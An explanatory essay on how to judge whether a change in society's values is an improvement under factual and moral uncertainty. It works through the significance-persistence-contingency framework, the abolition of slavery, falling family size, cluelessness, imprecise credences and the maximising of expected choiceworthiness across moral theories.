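# Judging whether a change in values is an improvement when we are unsure what is right

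## What it means to score a change in values

A value change is a lasting shift in what a society, or those with power in it, holds to be good, right or owed to others. Examples include the spread of a religion and the rejection of slavery. Some people now try to bring about such changes with the very long run in mind. They cannot work on every promising change, so they must rank them, usually by estimating how much better the world would be with the new values than without them. That estimate depends partly on facts, such as how long the new values would last, and partly on what makes one world better than another, which moral philosophers disagree about.

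Britain's turn against slavery is the main historical case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill's book on what people today owe to those who will live much later. The historian Wyman-McCarthy recounts in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that for most of the eighteenth century, few Britons thought about the Atlantic slave trade, and those who did saw it as a permanent part of the world. In the late 1780s a small group in London began to campaign against it. Within a few years petitions were reaching Parliament from all over the country and households were refusing slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and the Royal Navy spent decades suppressing other nations' slave ships.

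The long-run value of a change like that depends on how much better it makes each year, how long it lasts, and whether it would have happened soon anyway. A law that frees people for ten years is worth less than one that frees them for ten centuries, and either is worth much less if the same law would have passed a year later.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) turned these thoughts into a formula in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. They consider a feature of the world, F, and an event, E, that brings F about or prolongs it. A feature can be anything that adds value or takes it away; their examples include a headache, the QWERTY keyboard and the existence of human civilisation. Significance is the average value F adds per unit of time while it lasts. Persistence is how long F lasts once something has brought it about.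 Contingency is the share of that time during which F would not have existed without E.

Examples help to distinguish significance, persistence and contingency. In the blog post *Visualizations of the significance*, Jakob (2022) imagines the city of Oslo paying either for everyone's flu vaccinations or for snow sculptures in the parks. Both effects are gone by spring, but the vaccinations have greater significance because they do more good in the meantime. Stone sculptures might be less pretty than snow ones, but they would be more persistent. *What We Owe the Future* gives *Jane Eyre* as an example of high contingency, since nobody else would ever have written the novel if Charlotte Brontë had not. The book also discusses the glyptodonts, large armoured relatives of the armadillo that died out some 12,000 years ago. Their absence is about as persistent as anything can be, but MacAskill guesses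 that it was not very contingent, because other hunters would probably have killed them later if the last ones had spared them.

In symbols, let V be the total value that F contributes and T the total time for which F is present, given that E happens. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences that E makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then

Sig = ΔV / ΔT

Per = T

Con = ΔT / T

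When one multiplies the three together, T and ΔT cancel and ΔV remains: ΔV = Sig × Per × Con.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder work through a case with four periods, in which F would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value if it were present. Without E, F is present only in periods 2 and 3, for a total of 6. With E, it is present in all four, for a total of 15. So E adds 9 units of value and makes F present for 2 more periods. Significance is 9/2, persistence is 4, contingency is 2/4 or 1/2, and their product is 9. Adding the 1 and the 8 from the two extra periods gives the same answer more easily. The three factors become useful when we can't list the contributions period by period but can roughly estimate each factor. Rough estimates can be enough because some events differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

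Persistence times contingency is ΔT, the extra time that E adds. Historians disagree about how large it is for abolition. Christopher Leslie Brown, the historian on whose work MacAskill draws most heavily here, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that nobody can prove what would have happened without the antislavery movement. He thinks abolition was very unlikely, given where the world stood in the eighteenth century, and that without the movement slavery could have lasted into the early twentieth. He knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. Others put the contingency lower, including the historian David Eltis, who, according to *What We Owe the Future*, thinks a general trend towards liberal thought made abolition at least very likely.

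Suppose, to use invented numbers, that freedom from legal slavery lasts ten thousand years once won. If abolition would have come a century later without the campaign, contingency is 1/100 and the campaign added a hundred years of freedom. If abolition would never have come otherwise, contingency is 1 and the campaign added all ten thousand years, which makes it a hundred times as valuable at the same significance.

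The answer also depends on which event we choose as E. Eric Schliesser, in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill credits moral entrepreneurs with ending slavery and passes over revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. In the formula, these are different choices of E. The preaching of the early Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay, the Haitian Revolution of 1791 and the Act of 1833 may each have a different ΔT, though F is the same for all of them. Wyman-McCarthy notes a subtler difference of this kind between Brown, who stresses how unusual the moment was after Britain lost its American colonies, and MacAskill, who stresses what activists chose to do in it. If the moment was the main cause, other campaigners might have replaced any one who did not take part, and each person's contribution was less contingent than the movement as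 a whole.

People who focus on the long run care most about ΔT, because most effects fade. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a later essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill looks for effects that depend on which path history happens to take and that last about as long as the effects of extinction would.

MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of significance is awkward because it divides by only the time that E adds. In the four-period case, significance is 9/2, although F contributes 15/4 per period on average. If E improves F without prolonging it, ΔT is zero and Sig is undefined. They therefore sketch an alternative in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. The product in the same case is then 15/4 × 4 × 3/5, which is still 9. Significance no longer depends on what would have happened otherwise, but contingency becomes harder to estimate.

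### Where a moral theory comes in

Every number so far depends on V. Strictly, V is the value of a single feature, and the value of the whole world is, in the simplest case, the sum of the values of all its features. The contributions of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the four-period case were stipulated, but for a real value change the values have to come from a moral theory, meaning a view about which outcomes or acts are better or worse, and sometimes by how much. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder do not specify a theory, and their formula works with any that yields suitable numbers.

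In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws humanity's future as a curve whose height at each moment is the value of humanity at that moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the value of altering the future is the area between the old curve and the new one. For a classical utilitarian, the height is happiness minus suffering. Others might add knowledge, art or the natural environment, or subtract something for inequality. The method has two conditions, that value is at least roughly a quantity and that each contribution can be assigned to a time and added to the others. The goal of maximizing average wellbeing among all people who will ever live fails the second condition, because what one century adds depends on all the others. The curve also leaves out personal freedoms and unbreakable rules, insofar as they are not a matter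 of value.

Even among theories that meet both conditions, the choice of theory makes a large difference. Suppose that over the same four periods the population doubles from each period to the next, and that F makes every person's life better by the same amount. On a theory that values total wellbeing, F contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8. On a theory that values average wellbeing at each time, which also fits Ord's framework, F contributes 1 in every period. On a third theory, the custom that F displaced had a value of its own, greater than the gain in wellbeing, so F contributes −1 in every period. In every row of the table, the event adds periods 1 and 4.

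| Theory | Value of F in periods 1 to 4 | Sig | Per | Con | ΔV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 9/2 | 4 | 1/2 | 9 |
| Average wellbeing at each time | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Worth of the old custom | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 4 | 1/2 | −2 |

Only significance, and therefore ΔV, changes from row to row. How long F lasts and how much of that time is due to E are matters of fact, so people with opposed moral views can agree on both if they agree on what counts as F. Someone who regards forced prison labour as slavery, for example, will date the end of slavery differently. We can therefore write Sig_i for significance according to theory i and leave persistence and contingency without a subscript. Under the alternative definitions, moral disagreement affects a second factor as well. For example, contingency defined as ΔV/V is 3/5 on the total theory and 1/2 on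 the average theory.

### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about morals

Nobody knows for certain how long a value change will last. MacAskill and colleagues handle this in the standard way, by assuming that a decision-maker should maximise expected value, the average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the rule with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can give a patient with a minor skin complaint a drug that will partly cure him, an outcome worth 90. Of two other drugs, one would cure him completely, worth 100, and the other would kill him, worth −100, but she cannot tell which is which. Each of these has an expected value of 0, so she should prescribe the partial cure, even though she is certain that one of the others would be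 better.

When the rule is applied to a change in values, multiplying the separate averages of the factors can give the wrong result. Suppose a change is wholly contingent and there are two equally likely cases. In one, it is worth 10 a year for 10 years, totalling 100. In the other, it is worth 2 a year for 1,000 years, totalling 2,000. The expected value is 1,050, but average significance times average persistence is 6 × 505, or 3,030, nearly three times the correct figure. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder avoid this error by taking the expectations of V and T before forming the ratios.

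Unlike the factual uncertainty discussed so far, moral uncertainty can remain even when the facts are known. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine a government that knows for certain that a carbon tax would make people now living worse off and future people better off, with a net gain in welfare. Its members may still not know whether to impose the tax, because they do not know how to weigh the interests of future people against those of present people.

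The book describes such a state of mind with credences, which are degrees of belief, from 0 to 1, in a claim or theory. Someone might have a credence of 0.5 in the total-wellbeing theory, 0.3 in the average theory and 0.2 in the theory that gives weight to the old custom. The numbers need not be exact, and a "theory" can be as small as a single disputed consideration, such as whether killing is worse than letting die. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, think that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on their credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many others find this implausible because people cannot easily find out which principles are true and have to decide in the meantime.

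In practice the two kinds of uncertainty occur together, as two recent economic studies of emancipation in the United States show. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, argue that emancipation lowered output but lowered the costs of production much more, if we count the costs that slavery imposed on some 4 million enslaved people. They estimate that the net gain was equivalent to a 4% to 35% rise in the productivity of the whole economy. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, model an economy in which freed workers could move to any place and any occupation, and find that output would have risen by 9.1%. The disagreement about output is factual, and better evidence on where freed people could go and what they would have produced there should narrow it.

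In Allen and colleagues' model, emancipation also raises the welfare of the enslaved by roughly 1,200%, lowers the welfare of free workers by 0.7%, and eliminates the slaveholders' profits. Whether this is an improvement depends on whose interests count, which evidence cannot settle. The significance of emancipation is hugely positive on any theory that counts everyone's interests equally, but negative on a theory that counts only the interests of free people. Hardly anyone now gives the second theory any credence, which is why people so readily cite abolition as a case of moral progress. A campaigner weighing up a value change that is still in dispute can't rely on such agreement.

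The historical and social evidence gives the campaigner a single estimate of persistence and contingency, however rough, but the moral theories to which the campaigner gives some credence yield several values of Sig_i. If those values are all positive, the change is an improvement on every one of these theories, and only its size is in doubt. If some are negative, it is unclear whether to support the change or resist it, and a wrong choice is worse the longer the change lasts. We also have no guarantee so far that a unit of value is the same size on every theory. What single score, if any, can a value change have when the Sig_i differ, even in sign?

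## When it is unclear whether a change is good or bad

Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether a change makes things better or worse. It matters more than doubt about how much better or worse. Overestimating a good change wastes some of a campaigner's effort, but campaigning for a bad change in the belief that it is good makes the world worse, and does more harm the more the campaign succeeds. Sign uncertainty can arise because moral theories disagree about whether a known effect is good, or because the effects are too poorly understood for even someone certain of one theory to judge the change.

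### The fall in family size

Until the late nineteenth century, women in the United States had more than four children on average. The average was 1.66 when the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) wrote about it. Few people would call this decline a moral loss, and many would call it a gain, since smaller families gave women more freedom.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider the opposite possibility in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). If American fertility had never dropped below 4 children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people, roughly three times its actual population. Hundreds of millions more people would be enjoying life in a rich democracy, and the rest of the world would benefit from their scientific research. On the total-wellbeing theory, known as total utilitarianism, the new norm has arguably caused an enormous loss.

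Other theories reverse that verdict on the same facts, as some invented figures show. Suppose 350 million Americans now have an average wellbeing of 7, and that with large families there would have been a billion, with an average of 6 because of crowding. Total wellbeing is then 2.45 billion units instead of 6 billion, so on the total view the smaller families are a loss of 3.55 billion units. On the average-wellbeing theory, they are a gain of 1 point per person. A third view counts only how things go for people who exist whatever we do. On that view, the 650 million who never lived have lost nothing, and the change is neutral apart from its effects on everyone else.

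Each view has an implication that keeps many philosophers from being sure of it. On the total view, a vast population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller and very happy one. The average view leads to what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding a miserable life can be better than adding many good ones. If 100 people have a wellbeing of 10, adding one person who lives in misery, at −10, lowers the average to about 9.8, while adding 100 people with good lives at 5 lowers it to 7.5.

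The stakes rise if a norm of small families lasts. MacAskill pictures humanity's possible future as five million stick figures, each standing for the same large number of lives. Geruso and Spears estimate that three would remain if the whole world reached the American fertility rate and stayed there. For a total utilitarian, hardly any other change in values could matter as much, while on the average view the missing lives don't matter in themselves.

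MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even a utilitarian could dispute the case. They list the spread of factory farming, which now kills over 70 billion land animals a year, as another change a utilitarian might regret. A billion Americans would presumably eat more meat than 350 million do. If the suffering of the extra animals outweighs the happiness of the extra people, the verdict reverses again, this time because of a fact rather than a moral theory.

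### A worked example

Later sections also use the following invented example. A campaigner divides her credence among three moral theories, T1, T2 and T3. She can promote change D, which spreads one particular doctrine, or change R, which improves how people reflect, meaning how they revise their values through better information, argument and experience. She can also leave things as they are. A change's score on each theory is ΔV, the total value the change adds according to that theory. The example assumes for now that a unit of value is the same size on every theory.

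| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Change D: spread one doctrine | +10 | −8 | −2 |
| Change R: improve how people reflect | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D is an improvement only according to T1, so it has a 0.40 probability of being good and a 0.60 probability of being bad. It does not follow that she should oppose it, because the gain on T1 is larger than either loss. Weighting each score by her credence gives 4 − 2.8 − 0.5, or +0.7. (The next section discusses whether that average, the expected choiceworthiness of D, is the right thing to go by.) If the score on T1 were +8 instead of +10, the average would be −0.1, although the probability that D is good would still be 0.40. So a change's probability of being good does not determine how good it is on average. R is positive on all three theories, so it is both probably good and good on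 average.

### When the facts hide the sign

The table gives each theory an exact score. We can rarely do this for real changes in values, because most of their consequences lie far in the future.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) retells a story from a priest, Max Tremmel. Tremmel said that Johann Kühberger, his predecessor at the cathedral in Passau, had as a boy saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning. On any theory that gives weight to consequences, the rescue would have seemed right at the time, but its results were terrible. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness.

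Smaller acts have equally far-reaching effects. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves imagines someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This makes both of them, and everyone they get in the way of, a few seconds early or late. A few seconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg, so somebody will probably conceive a different child, and everything that child does will be a consequence of the help. These effects don't fade with time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the delay grows with each generation. The good and bad effects won't cancel out either. If each effect is the same size and independently good or bad, the typical size of their total, good or bad, grows with the square root of the number of effects. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out better than walking on.

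Greaves thinks that unforeseeable effects like these should not trouble anyone who goes by expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. The two stories deserve equal credence, so they cancel out when we compare expected values, and the foreseeable benefit decides the matter. She calls this simple cluelessness. Her argument relies on some form of the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal credence when no evidence favours any of them. Without restrictions, the rule contradicts itself. If all we know about a book is that its cover has one colour, the rule gives "red" a credence of 1/2 when the alternatives are red and not red, but 1/10 when they are red and nine other colours. Greaves replies that this shows only that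 the rule needs restricting, and that nobody could follow a doctor's advice about test results without something like it. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseen effects would tend to be substantially better than another's, other reasons to think they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out insecticide-treated nets against malaria. Saving a child's life affects the size of the population for decades. There are serious arguments that the world has too many people and serious arguments that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we have no justification for giving them equal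 weight.

Changes in values are nearly always of this complex kind, because people promote a doctrine for the systematic effects they expect it to have. A campaign to bring back large families, for example, could have both good and bad effects. Mogensen cites evidence that larger populations have produced more technical innovation, and also that population growth strains the natural world and reduces biodiversity. Even the direction of the first step can be unclear. In the malaria case, some studies find that parents respond to lower child mortality by having correspondingly fewer children, while others find that the fall in births only partly offsets the lives saved.

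The far future makes this much worse. Mogensen quotes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that, on total utilitarianism, cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. A change in values could easily raise or lower that risk by more than this, and no study could detect the effect. So even someone certain that total utilitarianism is right would not know whether to support the change.

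### Why a change can be neither better nor worse than doing nothing

Suppose the campaigner is sure of her moral theory, which values a change at +6 if it makes societies more cooperative and −4 if it makes them more rigid. If her credence in more cooperation is p, the expected value is 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4, which is positive when p is above 0.4. But if her evidence only narrows p to between 0.2 and 0.7, the expected value could be anything from −2 to +3.

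Many philosophers think that the rational response to such evidence is to have imprecise credences. Her state of mind is then a whole set of probability functions, one for each way of weighing the evidence that she has no reason to reject. Mogensen argues that for people in this state we cannot rule out the maximality rule, which is to prefer option A to option B if and only if

EV_p(A) > EV_p(B) for every probability function p in the set.

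In the example, the change has a higher expected value than doing nothing under some functions and a lower one under others. By the maximality rule, she should prefer neither the change nor doing nothing.

The two options are unranked rather than tied. If they were exactly equal, a small bonus to either one would make it better. But if the change brought a guaranteed extra benefit of 0.5, its expected value would range from −1.5 to +3.5, so there would still be no preference.

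Moral credences can be imprecise too, and then the sign of a change's average score can be indeterminate even if the facts are clear. If the credence in T1 can lie anywhere between 0.30 and 0.50, with the rest divided between T2 and T3 in the same proportions as before, the average score of change D runs from −0.85 to +2.25 and changes sign when the credence in T1 is about 0.355. Few people could honestly say that their credence in a moral theory is 0.40 and not 0.35. R does not have this problem, because its scores are all positive and so their average is positive whatever the weights.

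Mogensen applies the maximality rule to charity. Granting one wish through the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children, costs about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that malaria nets save a young child's life for under $4,500. He argues that because the long-run effects of the nets are so uncertain, a person who follows the rule and cares only about the impartial good need not prefer funding nets to granting a wish. He is still inclined to think that the charity evaluators' rankings are true, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them without playing down the uncertainty.

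Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. She compares three rules for imprecise credences. The most liberal permits both options, which seems too relaxed, since we don't agonise over a choice between two equally good things. The strictest permits neither. On the third, it is indeterminate whether either is permissible, and she thinks this best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. But she also points out that deciding whether to take a job or give up caffeine involves the same sort of inconclusive reasons, and most people choose without much distress. The discomfort may therefore come from something other than imprecise credences.

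### Consequences nobody has thought of

The arguments so far concern known possibilities with unknown probabilities. Recent work adds unawareness, which is the inability even to list the possibilities. Someone in 1800 who wondered whether to promote a doctrine of economic growth could not have assigned any probability to factory farming, because the idea did not exist. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we therefore cannot compare the expected values of different strategies for improving the world. He put the argument into three steps in a 2026 summary also titled *Cluelessness*:

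1. To prefer A to B on impartial grounds, we must have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If our grasp of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our grasp of the consequences is in fact that coarse for any pair of actions.

DiGiovanni concludes that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, but not that nothing matters. A rule against dishonesty or the virtue of compassion can still guide people who have no idea what the total consequences of their actions will be.

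The third step makes a very strong claim because it covers every pair of actions. Critics object that people also face unforeseen possibilities in ordinary decisions and are not clueless there. DiGiovanni replies that cluelessness begins only when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks comparisons of the impartial good do depend on such choices, because we understand the mechanisms poorly and have often discovered considerations that reversed earlier conclusions. That is a judgement about the state of our evidence, and reasonable people can disagree about where cluelessness begins.

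In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and time, held a competition for the best critique of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays and that the judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, had all written about cluelessness as a serious problem, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. Several entries bear on what the campaigner should do.

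### Four ways to respond

Someone unsure whether a change is good or bad could score it as zero, on the ground that its unknown good and bad effects cancel in expectation. This is right for a simple case like helping an old lady across the road. In complex cases, it mistakes having no verdict for a verdict of "exactly neutral". A tiny certain benefit would then be enough to justify a campaign whose long-run effects might be disastrous. DiGiovanni adds that learning of one new consequence should change our beliefs about the others we haven't thought of, so a perfect balance between them would be a coincidence.

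A more careful approach is to set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops two ways to do this. Both can produce circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A. They also favour work with near-term benefits over work on the long run. That preference is a serious drawback for judging value changes, because their long-run effects are the reason for wanting them.

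She could instead act on her best guess, assigning a single probability to each claim and choosing the option with the highest expected value. This always yields an answer. It also protects her from a problem that Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5. The first bet has a negative expected value if the claim's probability is above 0.6, and the second if it is below 0.4. The maximality rule therefore allows a person whose credences range from below 0.4 to above 0.6 to decline both bets and miss the guaranteed $5.

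The best objection to acting on a best guess is that the guess is arbitrary, so the decision is too. The case for D rests on a credence of 0.40, but 0.35 would have been just as reasonable and would have given the opposite answer. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, replies that the imprecise view has the same problem. If 0.40 is arbitrary, so is the choice of a range from 0.30 to 0.50 rather than 0.36 to 0.50, and on the narrower range D comes out better than the status quo. Carr seems right that arbitrary choices are unavoidable, but a range at least shows how much depends on them.

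A third course is to refuse to rank the options, but then one eccentric probability function is enough to block a preference. Magnus Vinding, in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), describes an action whose expected effects range from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing an immense amount of it. Under the maximality rule, we should not prefer this action to doing nothing. He proposes degrees of betterness. For a change whose range of expected values straddles zero, one simple measure is the midpoint of the range divided by half its width, which runs from −1 to 1. The change worth between −2 and +3 gets 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.2, a weak case in favour. Clifton objects that a related measure for comparing two options can reverse its ranking when we add the same background consequences to both, and that in practice the ends of the range are too vague to calculate with.

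Elliott Thornley argues that refusing to rank goes too far even if we accept imprecise credences. Suppose one campaign is worth 20 if some claim is true and nothing otherwise, a second is worth 20 if the claim is false and nothing otherwise, and a third is worth 1 either way. If the claim's probability could be anything from 0.02 to 0.98, neither of the first two beats the third on every probability function. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two has an expected value of 10 on every probability function, so we can rule out the third. Clifton calls the argument neat but doubts that we can identify such options in practice. He also notes that the option that is best on one probability function may be terrible on another.

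The last option is to look for changes that are positive on most views, as R is. Counting views is not enough, though. Suppose the doctrine behind D were already spreading and a campaign could stop it. Stopping it would score −10, +8 and +2, so it would be good on two of the three theories, with a combined credence of 0.60, but its average would be −0.7 because the loss on T1 is so large. R is attractive because it is positive on every theory to which the campaigner gives any credence.

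R's scores also depend on the assumption that the facts are known. In the comments under Vinding's essay, DiGiovanni objects that any concrete effort to make people better at reflecting and deciding will have large side effects, for example on which values become permanently fixed, and that we cannot tell whether these effects are good or bad. Vinding answers that such efforts also make people better able to act on considerations that nobody has thought of yet, so unawareness counts in their favour. He concedes that this reply needs more work. If DiGiovanni is right, the +3, +3 and +2 cover only R's intended effects, and its full score on each theory could be positive or negative.

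## Averaging across moral theories

Even if we set aside DiGiovanni's doubts and assume that the campaigner's scores for D and R cover all their effects, she still has three scores for each change, one from each theory, and she has to choose.

She could do what Jill, the doctor with three drugs, did, and take an average weighted by probability. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend this method. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option. On a theory concerned only with outcomes, the choiceworthiness of promoting a change is the ΔV that results. Other theories may also count how she promotes it, for instance whether she has to deceive people. If P(Tj) is her credence in theory Tj, and CWj(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of A is

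EC(A) = P(T1) × CW1(A) + P(T2) × CW2(A) + … + P(Tn) × CWn(A)

and the rule is to choose the option with the highest EC. D's average was 0.70. For R:

EC(R) = 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.75

The status quo gets 0, so she should promote R. Because the averages change with her credences, we can also use them to estimate the value of further moral inquiry, which a later section discusses.

### Following the likeliest theory

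A simpler rule, which philosophers call "my favourite theory", is to act on whichever theory one finds most credible. The campaigner's favourite is T1, at 0.40, so under this rule she should promote D, although her credence is 0.60 in theories on which D makes the world worse. The rule's great advantage is that she never has to compare scores on different theories.

The rule's main weakness is that its answer depends on how we count theories. Suppose she learns that T1 comes in two versions that differ on a point unrelated to D or R, and she finds them equally plausible. Each version now has a credence of 0.20, so T2 becomes her favourite at 0.35 and she should switch to R. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, reply that two versions count as one theory if she is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and Ord answer that real people would then have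 hardly any credence in their favourite theory. Their example is Tracy, who has 0.02 credence in utilitarianism. She divides the remaining 0.98 equally among 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. The rule requires her to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions agree that doing so is wrong.

She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, which for the campaigner is R, with a credence of 0.60. Splitting theories does not change what this rule recommends, but the rule ignores how much is at stake. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) describes a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view, on which giving to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving to close relatives is worth 10. The winner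 has a credence of 0.6 in a view that stresses family, on which the charity is worth 40 and the relatives 60. Giving to relatives is more likely to be right, but its expected choiceworthiness is 40, compared with 424 for the charity.

Both rules also exclude compromise. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets all of it, she will have a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets all of it, she will have 100. If Susan splits it, each will have 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it counts for nothing. Splitting is not the best option on either view, since it gives 98 rather than 100 if Charlotte's welfare counts equally and 49 rather than 50 if it counts for nothing. But splitting averages 73.5 across the two views, while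 each of the other options averages 50, so choosing either of them seems reckless.

### The analogy with factual uncertainty

The main argument for averaging is that we already do something like it with every other kind of uncertainty. As Makins points out, nobody uses one decision theory for the weather and another for financial markets. MacAskill and Ord describe Sophie, who is certain that it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. Her doubt may be factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt needed different rules, it could be worth a great deal of effort for her to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

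It makes sense to speak of the chance that a moral theory is true, despite the objection that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is a 7.

Brian Weatherson objects that the analogy fails when only a person's own good is at stake. In his example, Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows the art will be beautiful but that he won't enjoy it, and he thinks it unlikely, but possible, that seeing beauty is good for him anyway. If he gives up nothing by stopping, averaging favours the gallery, yet Weatherson sees no mistake in going straight home. MacAskill and Ord reply that Bob does give something up, since he could spend the time on something he enjoys. If two equally long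 routes led home and only one passed great architecture, they think he should take that one. I have no strong intuition about Bob either way, and such a minor case is a weak basis for rejecting the method.

The analogy does not settle how much risk to accept. It can be rational to prefer a certain $49 to a coin toss for $100, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard theory of choice allows people to be averse to risk in choiceworthiness too. MacAskill and Ord accept this, and claim only that whatever rule is right for factual uncertainty is also right for moral uncertainty. Risk aversion would strengthen the case for R, whose scores lie between 2 and 3, over D, whose scores run from −8 to 10.

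### How large is a unit?

The average for D assumes that a unit of value is the same size on T1 as on T2 and T3. If a unit on T1 is worth twice as much, D scores 20 and R scores 6 on that theory. Then EC(D) is 8 − 2.8 − 0.5, or 4.70, and EC(R) is 2.4 + 1.05 + 0.5, or 3.95, so she should promote D. The recommendation changes from R to D once units on T1 are about 1.73 times as large as the others.

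T1 does not determine which scale she should use. A theory's numbers usually come from its ranking of gambles. If getting B for certain is as good as an even gamble between A and C, then B lies halfway between A and C in value. Enough of these comparisons determine how every difference in value compares with every other, but they all remain true if we double the numbers. The units of temperature scales are also arbitrary, but we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because both measure the same temperatures, such as that of boiling water. To convert between moral theories, we need an intertheoretic comparison, a claim that a difference in value on one theory is equal to, larger than or smaller than a difference on another.

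Some moral theories are easy to compare. MacAskill and Ord imagine a version of utilitarianism that counts everybody's wellbeing except Richard Nixon's. It obviously agrees with ordinary utilitarianism about the value of everybody else's wellbeing. They also use agreement between views to estimate roughly how much is at stake if Peter Singer is right that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save $3,400, and MacAskill and Ord think this still holds if the money would only remove a one-in-ten chance of drowning. So the decision to give matters at least ten times as much if Singer is right as it does if he is wrong, and a credence of 0.1 in his view is enough to make giving the better choice.

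Other pairs of theories are hard to compare this way, even when they are closely related. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with a prioritarian view on which the value of a life is the square root of the years lived. Giving someone aged 16 nine more years is worth 9 on the first theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the second, which suggests that one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. Giving someone aged 64 the same nine years is worth 9 on the first and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 on the second, which suggests that one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units. Neither theory gives a reason to use one age rather than the other.

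The total and average theories of wellbeing present a similar problem. On the invented figures in the last section, small families in the United States reduced total wellbeing by 3.55 billion units and raised average wellbeing by 1 unit. If a unit counts equally on both theories, the campaigner should regard the new norm as a loss unless her credence in the total theory is below about 1 in 3.55 billion. But counting units equally means that the two theories assign the same value to a world with one inhabitant. If we instead made them assign the same value to a world of 10^100 people, the average theory would dominate almost every real decision.

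The philosopher Brian Hedden regards this kind of domination, or "swamping", as a reason to reject the method. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we accept swamping when we are uncertain about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere. That hypothesis would rightly have dominated any calculation made before physicists checked it, because so much was at stake. The reply works where we know that more is at stake on one theory than on another, but we do not know this for the total and average theories.

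### Putting incomparable theories on one scale

If two theories share no unit, we can still rescale their scores so that some feature of them matches, which philosophers call normalisation. Ted Lockhart proposed making the difference in score between the best and worst available options the same on every theory. For the campaigner, this range is 10 on T1, 11 on T2 and 4 on T3. Dividing each theory's scores by its range gives D an average of 0.02 and R an average of 0.34.

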